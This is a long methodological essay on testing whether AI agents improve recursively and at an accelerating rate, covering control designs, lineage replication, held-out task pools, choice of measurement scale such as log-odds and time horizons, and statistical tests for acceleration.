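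*Hyperagents* controls for familiarity with the original field by testing its improvers, called meta agents, in a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. One trial transfers the whole program, so the starting task agent changes along with the meta agent. The November 2026 version also transfers each part separately, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the meta agent. This second trial is much better evidence of recursive gain because it separates the meta agent's effect from the task agent's.

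The experimenter also has to decide whether the improvers may gather their own evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes trials in which both improvers receive the same data from interactive trials, in which each collects its own within the same resource limits. For a coding agent, a same-data trial would give both improvers the same failure logs, while an interactive trial would let them run their own tests. An improver that is good at choosing tests would show that advantage only in the interactive trial. The survey calls for a positive gain as well as a relative advantage. An improver that makes an agent 1 point worse beats one that makes it 3 points worse, but neither has improved the agent.

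Language models behave partly at random, so one trial per improver provides little evidence of how well it performs. Sunehag proposes comparing the budgets that two improvers need to reach the same gain equally reliably, for example in 80% of attempts.

Even a clear result covers only one step. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a test of the next step, in which an updated improver revises itself. The revised improver must beat both its parent and a control revision that the same parent wrote without using its newly acquired knowledge. For robots, this would take four learners trained on real hardware for every seed, and about 1,200 practice runs. To claim that improvers are getting better at an increasing rate, a team would have to repeat same-start comparisons along the lineage and find a growing advantage. Of the 26 studies in the review by Chen and colleagues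 that claimed a better improver, only four completed even the first step, a same-start comparison on a matched budget.

### Lineages, archives and rejected proposals

The lineage is the unit of replication. A lineage that tests a thousand candidates provides only one independent observation of whether gains rise, because all of its candidates depend on the same early choices. One lucky edit in the first round can help every later generation. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. Srikanth and colleagues used three seeds for each improver in their same-start trial, too few to support a conclusion. In the review by Chen and colleagues, 73% of studies reported a single run or did not give the number of runs.

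Two generations yield two gains, the minimum for seeing a change but far too few for seeing a trend. Longer lineages make a gradual trend easier to detect, but they require more resources and may run out of room for improvement. Running more lineages shows how much of the pattern is due to chance. Researchers can calculate how many lineages they need from the smallest effect that matters and the variation between lineages, which a short pilot can estimate.

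In the simplest design, each accepted agent replaces the last and the others disappear. Other designs keep an archive and return to older versions. *Hyperagents* chooses parents with a weight that rises with an agent's score and falls with its number of working offspring:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of offspring)

Here m is the average score of the three best agents. An agent that scores exactly m and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.1 lower and has no offspring gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is almost three times as likely to become the next parent. This helps the search when a promising line stops improving and one that seemed mediocre leads to better agents.

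The branches of an archive share ancestors, so the whole archive counts as one lineage, and a second observation requires a second archive. To measure gains across rounds, it is safer to pick the agent with the best selection score after each round and then test it on the held-out tasks. Tracing the path back from the final winner is less reliable because nobody could have picked out that path in advance.

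For a first experiment on acceleration, a single line in which a candidate is accepted only if it beats its predecessor is easier to interpret than an archive. The published comparisons do not show how much performance that choice would sacrifice. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, every new agent became the next parent, even if it was worse, so their comparison also removed the rejection of bad edits.

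Most proposals fail under any of these rules. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. One accepted generation took two proposals and two others took 22 each, so gain per accepted generation is a poor measure of gain per unit of effort. The number of acceptances is also weak evidence of improvement. Under simple assumptions, Chen and colleagues calculate that noise alone would produce about four acceptances in 99 proposals even if none were a real improvement.

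Counting rounds of equal budget, rather than accepted generations, keeps the budget behind each measurement the same. A round that produces no successor counts as a gain of zero, and the team can also report the gain per accepted generation. The team also needs a rule for lineages that end because an edit destroyed the agent's ability to edit code, which may happen even when the edit raises its score. Excluding these lineages would make the progress of the surviving ones look typical.

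### Held-out tasks and advance registration

The experiment needs three separate pools of tasks. The agent sees its results on the first pool while it works. Results on the second determine which successors to keep, and results on the third measure progress. AIDE² follows this pattern by showing its agents public scores, selecting among them with a private score, and testing the result on four outside benchmarks. The team can save every generation and score them all on the third pool after the lineages finish, so that those scores can't influence a later round.

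These pools can easily overlap. In one of the *SIA* experiments, a legal classification task, the reward for training the weights came from running the model's programs on the test cases, so the final test score was no longer a held-out result. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 60% reported a test on tasks not used in selection. When people carefully recoded a random sample of the studies, the share was 45%.

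The third pool should differ enough from the others that doing well on it requires general skill. In the robotics part of *Hyperagents*, agents practise by writing reward functions (the scoring rules used in training) that teach a simulated robot to walk. For the final test, they write one that teaches the robot to raise its body as high as possible. A good walking reward is useless for this task.

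Before the main runs begin, the team should register the choices that could otherwise bend towards the result:

- **The scale and the denominator.** As the earlier examples showed, either choice can reverse the answer.
- **The statistical test and its outcome measure.** *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* warns that final performance, the area under the learning curve and the cost of reaching a threshold answer different questions. The same-start trial of AIDE² illustrates the danger. Both improvers finished with almost equal scores, but the newer one got there in about half as many steps. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could report either a tie or a doubling of speed.
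- **The stopping rule.** A team that stops after an unusually good round will tend to find acceleration. The number of rounds should be fixed, and the improvers in every run should receive the same information about how many remain. An agent that knows its deadline may take different risks near the end.
- **The smallest effect of interest.** If gains grow by 10% a round, the tenth is about 2.4 times the first. At 2% a round it is only 1.2 times the first, and an experiment may have no realistic chance of detecting that.

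### Published criteria for recursive self-design

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, set out four conditions for what they call recursive self-design:

1. There is a target AI system whose design people can inspect and modify.
2. An AI-driven process proposes changes to that system.
3. Results on an outside task influence which changes survive.
4. Surviving versions can serve as starting points for later rounds.

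Under these criteria, a new scaffold counts if it materially changes how the agent uses its language model, even if the agent does not rewrite its weights. Li and colleagues regard a different retry count or temperature (how random the model's output is) as weak evidence, because an ordinary optimiser can adjust such numbers within a fixed design. A new editing tool or a new way of ranking candidate fixes is stronger evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine fully meets all four conditions. ShinkaEvolve does not fully meet them, because it uses language models mainly to evolve programs for particular problems rather than the machinery that improves those programs.

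The four conditions set no requirement for the rate of improvement, so a lineage whose gains shrink every round can satisfy them all. AIDE²'s main run can too, even though a fixed outside agent does the editing, because the fourth condition requires later rounds to build on a surviving version but doesn't require that version to do the building. Sunehag's requirement that the predecessor contribute to its successor fills this gap. The conditions also don't require repeated lineages, matched budgets, held-out tasks or the frozen-improver control. They are useful for checking whether a system is worth testing for acceleration.

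Li and colleagues also published a small protocol, MetaAI-Mini, without results. It has ten programming tasks and five generations, and it accepts a successor only if it solves more tasks than its predecessor. If the first agent solves six tasks, only four remain, so the lineage can have four successors only if each gains exactly one task. If each gain had to be larger than the last, there could be at most two gains, such as one task and then three. The protocol suits a classroom demonstration of the loop, but a test for acceleration needs many more tasks.

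### Cost and realism

Scaffold-only experiments are the most practical place to start because the team can copy an agent by copying its files, and each generation is ready as soon as its tests finish. But one run of AIDE² still took eight days, and Srikanth and colleagues considered a conclusive same-start trial prohibitively expensive because it would need more seeds and a full set of outside tests for each seed.

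The frozen language model also limits what such an experiment can show. Hebbar and colleagues observe that scaffold edits tend to improve parsing, retries and tool handling, and seldom add reasoning that the model could not already produce. In *SIA*, after scaffold changes had stalled, progress continued when they began training the weights. The combined system also received more rounds of work, so the comparison does not show how much weight training would add on an equal budget. But it suggests that a plateau in a scaffold-only lineage may be due more to the frozen model than to recursion.

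Training a small model lowers the cost again and includes real learning. In *research loops and self-improvement* (2026), a coding agent edits a short training script, and each training run lasts five minutes. About 50 runs fit in a window of four and a quarter hours, and the project repeats each condition ten times. It locks the evaluation code, compares the agents with random search, and includes control runs in which the score is constant or pure noise. These practices would be good in any design. However, the coding agent never changes. To close the loop, the newly trained model would have to write the next training script, and a model trained for five minutes can't do that. A compromise is to train a small set of additional weights on a capable open model, as *SIA* does, and then use the trained model as the improver.

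A full-model experiment would train a complete new model in each generation and use it to develop the next. This design comes closest to what AI companies do, but the controls become almost impossible to run, because a frozen-improver run would require building a second frontier model with last year's assistant, at full cost. Same-start comparisons remain affordable, because old and new models can attempt the same research task, as in Anthropic's code-speed test.

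| Design | What successors inherit | Feasible controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold only | Code, prompts, tools and notes | Repeated lineages, frozen improver, same start | The language model never improves |
| Small-model training | A training script, notes and possibly weights | Many repeats, frozen improver, same start | The trained model is usually too weak to be the improver |
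| Added weights on a capable open model | Scaffold and trained weights | A few repeats, frozen improver, same start | Each generation needs a training run |
| Full model | A complete new model and its tools | Mostly same start | One lineage, with changing staff and computation |

### A protocol for a first experiment

This version suits a team with a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The quantities are starting points, which a pilot should correct.

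1. Write down a claim that the results could contradict. For example: "Over eight rounds with equal budgets, the gain per round on held-out tasks rises by at least 10% a round, and it rises faster than with a frozen improver."
2. Choose a starting agent that can already edit code and return answers in the right format. List the parts that successors may change. Lock the language model, tools, evaluator and selection rule.
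3. Divide the tasks into a visible pool, a private selection pool and a test pool that stays closed until every run has finished.
4. Cap the tokens and GPU-hours for each round, including failed proposals and testing. Log wall-clock time and every human repair.
5. Run two short pilot lineages. Use them to find faults and estimate how much lineages vary, then leave them out of the analysis.
6. Register the scale, denominator, statistical test, stopping rule, smallest effect of interest and treatment of broken lineages.
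7. Run six recursive lineages for eight rounds each, and save the complete agent after every round.
8. Make a copy of each lineage after its first round. In the copy, let the original agent do the editing for the other seven rounds.
9. Run two further lineages with shuffled scores, to measure how much progress the procedure reports when its feedback is meaningless.
10. From each recursive lineage, take the improver from the start, from round 4 and from round 8. Let each work for one round on three unfamiliar agents, without access to the lineage's archive.
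11. Open the test pool and score all the saved agents under identical conditions.
12. Publish every lineage, including the failures, with its logs and actual spending.

Steps 7 to 10 take 48, 42, 16 and 54 rounds, or 160 in total. Before committing, the team should multiply the cost of one round by 160 and add the cost of the pilots and the final tests. If the experiment would cost too much, the team can use fewer rounds or a cheaper agent, but it should keep the frozen-improver runs.

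## Choosing the scale on which improvement is measured

A test for acceleration compares gains from different rounds, so a unit of gain has to mean the same thing in each round. Suppose four successive versions of a coding agent solve 50, 70, 85 and 94% of the held-out tasks. Measured in percentage points, the gains are 20, 15 and 9, and improvement seems to be slowing.

Researchers often use log-odds instead. The odds of success are the share of tasks solved, p, divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

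log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

| Version | Tasks solved | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 0.00 | – |
| 2 | 70% | 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 85% | 15 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 94% | 9 | 2.75 | 1.02 |

Now the lineage is speeding up. Both scales put the versions in the same order and both calculations are correct.

This can happen with any three rising scores. Some rescaling that keeps their order will make the second gain larger than the first, and another will make it smaller. If a score x changes smoothly and y = g(x) is the same score on a new scale, then

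acceleration of y = g′(x) × acceleration of x + g″(x) × (speed of x)²

The last term comes entirely from the curvature of the conversion g. If x rises at a steady speed, that curvature alone determines whether y speeds up or slows down. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit has no such effect because the conversion is a straight line, so g″ is zero.

Researchers need a reason for choosing their scale that doesn't depend on the result. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such reason exists for AI capability as a whole. A higher benchmark score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't establish how much better.

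Some of the most useful comparisons need only the order of the results. The winner of a same-start comparison wins on every scale that preserves this order, and so does a recursive lineage that finishes ahead of its frozen-improver control. Over repeated trials, this holds for the median result but may not hold for the average. A dispute about scales can therefore undermine a claim of acceleration without undermining a claim of recursive gain.

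### Accuracy and log-odds

One point of raw accuracy is one hundredth of the tasks in a particular suite. That is a sensible unit when the tasks are the work somebody wants done and each is worth about the same. For a company with 1,000 similar bug reports a month, each point means ten more bugs fixed a month. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of skill, because the score can't rise above 100% and depends on which tasks the suite's designers happened to include. If they included many similar tasks, the score will jump when a model learns to do them.

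A gain of one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, wherever the agent starts. Going from 50 to 53% is a gain of 0.12 units, and going from 94 to 97% is a gain of 0.72. This weighting makes sense if the claim is about reliability. But log-odds are infinite at 100%, and near the top a few tasks with wrong answer keys can decide the result.

A survey of capability metrics by METR (2026) includes a related scale, the number of "nines" of reliability, or −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Success rates of 90, 99 and 99.9% score 1, 2 and 3. On this scale, the four versions above would gain 0.22, 0.30 and 0.40, an even clearer acceleration. Whether the scale is appropriate depends on the task. As Lewis notes, an autopilot may be useless until it can handle the last fraction of a per cent of cases, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs might be transformative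 at any success rate above zero.

The choice of scale also affects which real results show more improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The shorter tasks improved slightly more in percentage points (23 against 22), but the longer tasks improved more in log-odds (1.28 against 1.05).

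### Task time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete the tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times sets each task's length. (For some tasks METR relies on estimates.) The AI agent makes six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve to the results, which Lewis writes as

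P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, it will complete about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 24 minutes.

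An hour on this scale is an hour's work for a skilled person who is new to the project. It isn't how long the agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

Progress in a model's time horizon looks very different in hours than on a logarithmic scale. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. In minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings. The logarithmic scale is better for testing acceleration, because a horizon that doubles every four months accelerates when plotted in hours even though its doubling time is constant. On the logarithmic scale, acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)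 puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months.

However, the log horizon is a weak check on raw accuracy. Lewis finds that on METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly six more percentage points of tasks solved, so the two curves have nearly the same shape.

The measured rate also depends on several choices that have nothing to do with the models:

- **The tasks.** When METR (2026) enlarged its suite and removed flawed tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.
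- **The success level.** Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, observes that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on it or slightly below at 80%.
- **The people.** Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks from their own codebase. A constant error of that kind would move every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time alone. An error that grew with the length of the task would change the doubling time.
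- **The curve.** Lewis describes an odd case in which changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner.

### How a capability index works

A time horizon requires every model to attempt the same suite. Most models have results on only a few benchmarks, and rarely the same few. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this with item response theory, a statistical method that test designers developed for comparing people who have sat different exams. Its central equation is

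score of model m on benchmark b = σ(αᵇ(Cₘ − Dᵇ))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models of similar capability.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Model A scores 88%, which corresponds to a capability of 2 on the logistic curve. Model B scores 27%, which corresponds to −1, so A is 3 units more capable than B. If A scores 50% on a harder benchmark with the same discrimination, that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. A third model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark has a capability of 3, which makes it 4 units more capable than B, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch estimates the capabilities of about 200 models and the difficulties and discriminations of about 50 benchmarks together, by finding the values that best fit all the scores.

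The zero point and unit size of Epoch's capability index are arbitrary. Epoch once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, though only the scaling convention changed. It therefore makes no sense to call a model 10% more capable because its score is 10% higher, and researchers should look for acceleration in points gained per year. They should also check which version of the index a score comes from, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses the company's internal version, which is separate from the public one.

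Even the spacing between points depends on an assumption. With the logistic curve, a rise from 88 to 95% represents a larger gain in capability than a rise from 22 to 37%. With a straight line, it would represent less than half the gain. The benchmark data can't be used to tell which is right, since both curves explain 86 to 87% of the variation in scores. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, affecting the fine detail more than the broad trend.

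A bigger worry is that benchmarks change along with the models. Designers write new tests to separate the newest models, often in the areas where those models are strongest. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. If tests increasingly favour what models have just become good at, the index can curve upward even if the models are improving at a steady rate.

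The index and time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year after. The two measures may not independently confirm each other, because METR's suite combines a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks, and the best models moved from the first set to the second at around the same time. Lewis suspects that both curves may share one flaw but calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would also fit the data.

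### Cost and work

The money or computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance is an attractive scale because both have a true zero, and a dollar is worth the same wherever the model is on a benchmark. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026 because of better algorithms, an average of about 2.5-fold a year.

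A logarithmic scale is usually the natural choice for cost. If the cost falls from $100 to $50 and then to $25, the saving shrinks from $50 to $25, but each step is one halving. Burtsev's capability scale, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, averages these logarithmic falls across its tasks. If the cost of one task drops from $80 to $20 and that of another from $10 to $5, the average is one and a half halvings.

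When success depends partly on luck, the cost of a success should include the cost of the failed attempts. METR describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. An attempt that costs $2 and works 40% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $5. This assumes that a model will eventually succeed if it keeps trying, which is often false. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours.

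A scale based on the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can't be used until some model can reach that level. New models often achieve results that their predecessors couldn't have achieved at any cost. The cost of matching GPT-2 could keep halving at the same rate while progress at the frontier stalled, or hardly change while the frontier advanced rapidly. Tracking costs at several performance levels helps, but comparing a halving at an easy level with a halving at a hard one still assumes that the two are equivalent.

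The most direct scale for recursive self-improvement is the work needed for a comparable further improvement, the quantity in Sunehag's criterion. The NanoGPT speedrun provides unusually good data on this. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, and 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

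METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. It calculated each model's expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as a person with the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best two models found real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

The choice between equal percentages and equal amounts matters here too. One per cent of 45 minutes is 27 seconds, but one per cent of two minutes is just over a second. Percentages seem right for a training method that other people will use at many scales. Measured in seconds, almost any optimisation project would appear to slow almost to a stop. An expenditure horizon stops working once agents beat people at every budget, because the human and agent performance curves never cross. The ratio of the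 agent's cost to the human cost for the same result would still work.

### When the hard tasks run out

A benchmark is saturated when the newest models solve nearly all of it. Accuracy then has to level off, however fast the models are improving. Switching to log-odds removes the ceiling, but the benchmark still gives little information about how much the models differ. With 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the log-odds (the typical size of a chance error) is 0.20 for an agent that solves half of them and 0.42 for one that solves 94%. In the opening example, the last gain in log-odds was only 0.13 larger than the one before it. To distinguish that difference from chance, the team would need about 13,000 tasks, even if every result were independent.

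Time horizons have the same weakness. In January, METR acknowledged that its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66, a span of 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers 16 months of progress, so the measurement could easily miss a real acceleration in the months before the release. By May, METR was labelling every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

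The newest model always has the fewest tasks that are still hard for it, and it also matters most for deciding whether improvement has begun to accelerate.

One partial remedy is to measure horizons at a higher success rate. METR's suite still has plenty of headroom at 80% success, as Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, but 80% horizons measure something different, and METR says that going as far as 99% would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Another partial remedy is to limit the number of tokens agents can use. The UK's AI Security Institute capped agents at 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests because, without the cap, they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

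The best remedy is to write harder tasks, as METR did for its November update, in which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. Long tasks take a lot of work to prepare because somebody has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes. A new suite also changes the scale, so the team should run some older models on it as well before comparing rates. Otherwise, the effect of changing the tasks may be mistaken for a change in the rate of improvement.

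### Research skill and general usefulness

Any of these scales can be applied to the wrong ability. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. It could accelerate while broad capability kept rising at its old rate, for example if algorithms were easy to test automatically but most other work was not. A general index might then miss the acceleration, while a coding benchmark would show an acceleration that did not extend to most of the economy.

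Recent results suggest that success on one kind of task may not carry over to another, even inside a research laboratory. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In software, passing automatic tests may not make code acceptable either. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software repairs.

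Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success on its own internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company can't establish a lasting gap, but they show why the pace of research shouldn't be inferred from a benchmark of tidy problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR similarly warned that the index behind its estimate for Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

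To show that later generations are better improvers, researchers need to measure how well each generation makes improvements. In the laboratory, they can give every generation the same starting point and compare how much each one improves on it. For a company's models, they can measure success on real research tasks, preferably including the choice of what to try next.

### Matching the scale to the claim

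Lewis's argument rules out a neutral scale for capability in general, but most claims worth testing are more specific. One such claim is that the cost of matching last year's model is halving faster than before, and its truth does not depend on what capability is.

| Claim | Main scale | Useful second scale |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does a growing share of a fixed body of work | Percentage of tasks solved | Log-odds |
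| The agent is becoming more reliable | Log-odds or nines | Percentage of tasks solved |
| Agents can handle longer tasks | Doublings of the 50% time horizon | Doublings of the 80% time horizon |
| Models are improving across many fields | Points on a capability index | Cost of reaching several fixed levels |
| AI is becoming more efficient | Halvings of cost at fixed performance | Score at fixed spending |
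| The system is becoming a better improver | Work per comparable improvement | Gain from a common start on a fixed budget |

Researchers can plot the same scores on a second scale, such as log-odds as well as percentage points, to check whether the conclusion about acceleration depends on the spacing of the units. Replotting can't reveal a bias in the tasks, which requires a measure built from different tasks or from costs. If the main scale shows acceleration and the second doesn't, researchers should report both results and limit the claim to the main scale's units, since the data may support only a statement such as "Log-odds of success rose faster each round."

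A team running its own experiment can avoid part of the problem by choosing the difficulty of the tasks. If a pilot suggests that the agents' scores will stay between about 25% and 75%, a one-point gain at either end of that range is at most a third larger in log-odds than a one-point gain in the middle. The choice of scale will then seldom change the conclusion about acceleration, unless the acceleration is very slight. In the opening example, a one-point gain was more than four times as large in log-odds at 94% as at 50%.

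## Statistical tests for a rising, constant or falling rate

Once a team has chosen a scale, it has to decide whether the gains in each lineage's scores are growing or only look that way by chance. A lineage may have only six scores, whereas climate scientists asking whether global warming has accelerated have hundreds of monthly temperatures. The choice of test and the number of lineages therefore matter a great deal.

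Suppose a team runs six recursive lineages and scores the original agent and five generations in each. Each frozen-improver run branches off from one of them after the first round, so both arms of the experiment share their first gain. The average gains, in log-odds, are:

| Arm | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 3 | Gain 4 | Gain 5 | Trend per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.34 | +0.035 |
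| Frozen improver | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.015 |

If the original agent solves 34% of the held-out tasks, the fifth generation solves about 66% in the recursive arm and 55% in the frozen arm. The recursive arm's gain per generation also grows in percentage points, from 4.6 to 8.0, so the direction of the result is the same on both scales.

### The trend in successive gains

The simplest test fits a straight line through the gains. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that the true gain is the same in every generation. With five gains, g₁ to g₅, the slope of the line is

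trend = (−2g₁ − g₂ + g₄ + 2g₅) ÷ 10

Suppose chance adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 to each gain. The standard error of the trend is then 0.06 ÷ √10, or 0.019. A trend of 0.035 in a single lineage would be 1.8 standard errors from zero, which isn't enough to reject a constant rate at the usual 5% level even if the team knew the size of the noise exactly.

The first and last gains affect this calculation most, and the middle one has no effect. A single early repair that raised the first gain from 0.20 to 0.40 would lower the trend to −0.005. A straight line can also miss a change that reverses. Gains of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 have a trend of zero, although the lineage sped up and then slowed down. The gains are worth plotting before testing.

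### The squared term in a curve

A team can also fit a curve to the scores themselves:

score = a + b × t + c × t²

Here t counts generations. Each gain exceeds the one before it by 2c, so the null hypothesis of a constant rate is that c equals zero. If each score has independent noise of size s, and n is the number of scored versions including the original agent, the standard error of c is

s ÷ √(n(n² − 1)(n² − 4) ÷ 180)

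The standard error of c is about 0.27s for five versions and 0.04s for ten. In the example, the trend of 0.035 corresponds to a c of 0.0175. With 400 independent tasks and a success rate near 50%, s is about 0.1, so the true value of c is only two thirds of its standard error with five versions but four times its standard error with ten. Going from five versions to ten divides the standard error by about six, whereas doubling the number of tasks divides it by only 1.4.

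The squared term assumes that the rate rises by the same amount in every generation, which may not be true. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) compared the squared term with two alternatives. The first was t × log(t), which implies an acceleration that fades with time. Once the linear trend was removed, this term had a correlation of 0.97 with the squared term, so agreement between the two tests meant little. In the second, the exponent was estimated from the data, which made the standard errors several times larger. A significant squared term is therefore good evidence against a constant rate but weak evidence about the shape of the curve, so a team shouldn't extend the fitted curve to predict later generations.

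### Scoring noise and inherited luck

The formula for the squared term works only if the errors in the scores are independent. Suppose the third version scores too high by chance. The gain leading to it will look too large, and the next gain too small by the same amount. Because these errors largely cancel, a long lineage can reveal a slight trend even when each score is noisy.

Luck that later versions inherit doesn't cancel out. If the improver happens to find an unusually good edit in the third round, every later version keeps the benefit, so that round's gain is too large and later gains don't offset it. The scores then follow a random walk, in which each chance step adds to all the earlier ones. If inherited luck adds noise of size σ to each of m gains, the standard error of the trend in the gains is σ ÷ √(m(m² − 1) ÷ 12). The noise of 0.06 per gain in the example is of this kind.

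| Scored versions | Error in the trend from scoring noise | Error in the trend from inherited luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53s | 0.45σ |
| 6 | 0.33s | 0.32σ |
| 10 | 0.09s | 0.13σ |

An ordinary curve fit underestimates the effect of noise that each version inherits from the last. This noise accumulates as a random walk, which often bends smoothly for several steps. The fitted curve follows the bend, so the remaining scatter looks small. If all the noise is inherited, the standard error from the fit is about 37% too small with six versions and more than 50% too small with ten.

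The team can separate scoring noise from inherited luck by scoring its saved agents again on fresh tasks, because only the scoring noise will change. Inherited luck also makes lineages drift apart. If luck adds noise of 0.06 to each gain, the typical spread between lineages reaches about 0.13 after five generations. *Sequentially Updated Residuals and Detection of Stationary Errors in Polynomial Regression Models* (2010) develops a test of whether the errors around a curved trend form a random walk, but six or even ten scores are probably too few for such a test to be reliable.

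Errors that persist for a while and then fade cause similar trouble. In the global temperature record, *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.53 between successive errors. With that correlation taken into account, the apparent surge in warming since the 1970s is no longer significant and would need to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. For tests of a shift in an average, *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) gives an approximate correction that multiplies the threshold by √((1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.53, the threshold rises by a factor of 1.8.

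### Testing across lineages

A lineage can accelerate by luck. It may happen to build a good debugging tool in its first round, use it to build better tools, and gain more every round as a result. Its scores could follow a smooth, accelerating curve even if most other lineages would have progressed differently, so detecting this kind of luck requires comparing several lineages.

The test should therefore treat each lineage as one observation. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, define the sample size as the number of units that researchers assign independently to a treatment. Weighing the brains of one male and one female mouse five times each produces ten numbers but can't show whether males have heavier brains than females. They also examined 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured the offspring, a design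 rather like a lineage, and found that only 22% clearly used the correct sample size.

In practice, the team calculates a trend for each lineage and then runs a t-test on those trends:

t = average trend ÷ (standard deviation of the trends ÷ √number of lineages)

*On summary measure analysis of linear trend repeated measures data* (Vossoughi, Ayatollahi and colleagues, 2012) tested this approach in simulations, some with only five measurements per subject and five subjects per group. When errors persisted from one measurement to the next, the t-test had a false positive rate near the intended 5%. A more complex model that wrongly treated the errors as independent produced false positives in 17 to 38% of simulations.

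Suppose the first three lineages in the example have trends of 0.016, 0.035 and 0.054. The average is 0.035 and the standard deviation is 0.019, which gives a t of about 3.2. This isn't significant in a two-sided 5% test, which requires a t of at least 4.30 because three lineages give only a rough estimate of how much trends vary.

The other three lineages have trends of 0.011, 0.036 and 0.058. The average and the spread hardly change, but with six lineages t rises to about 4.5 and the critical value falls to 2.57, so the team can reject a constant rate.

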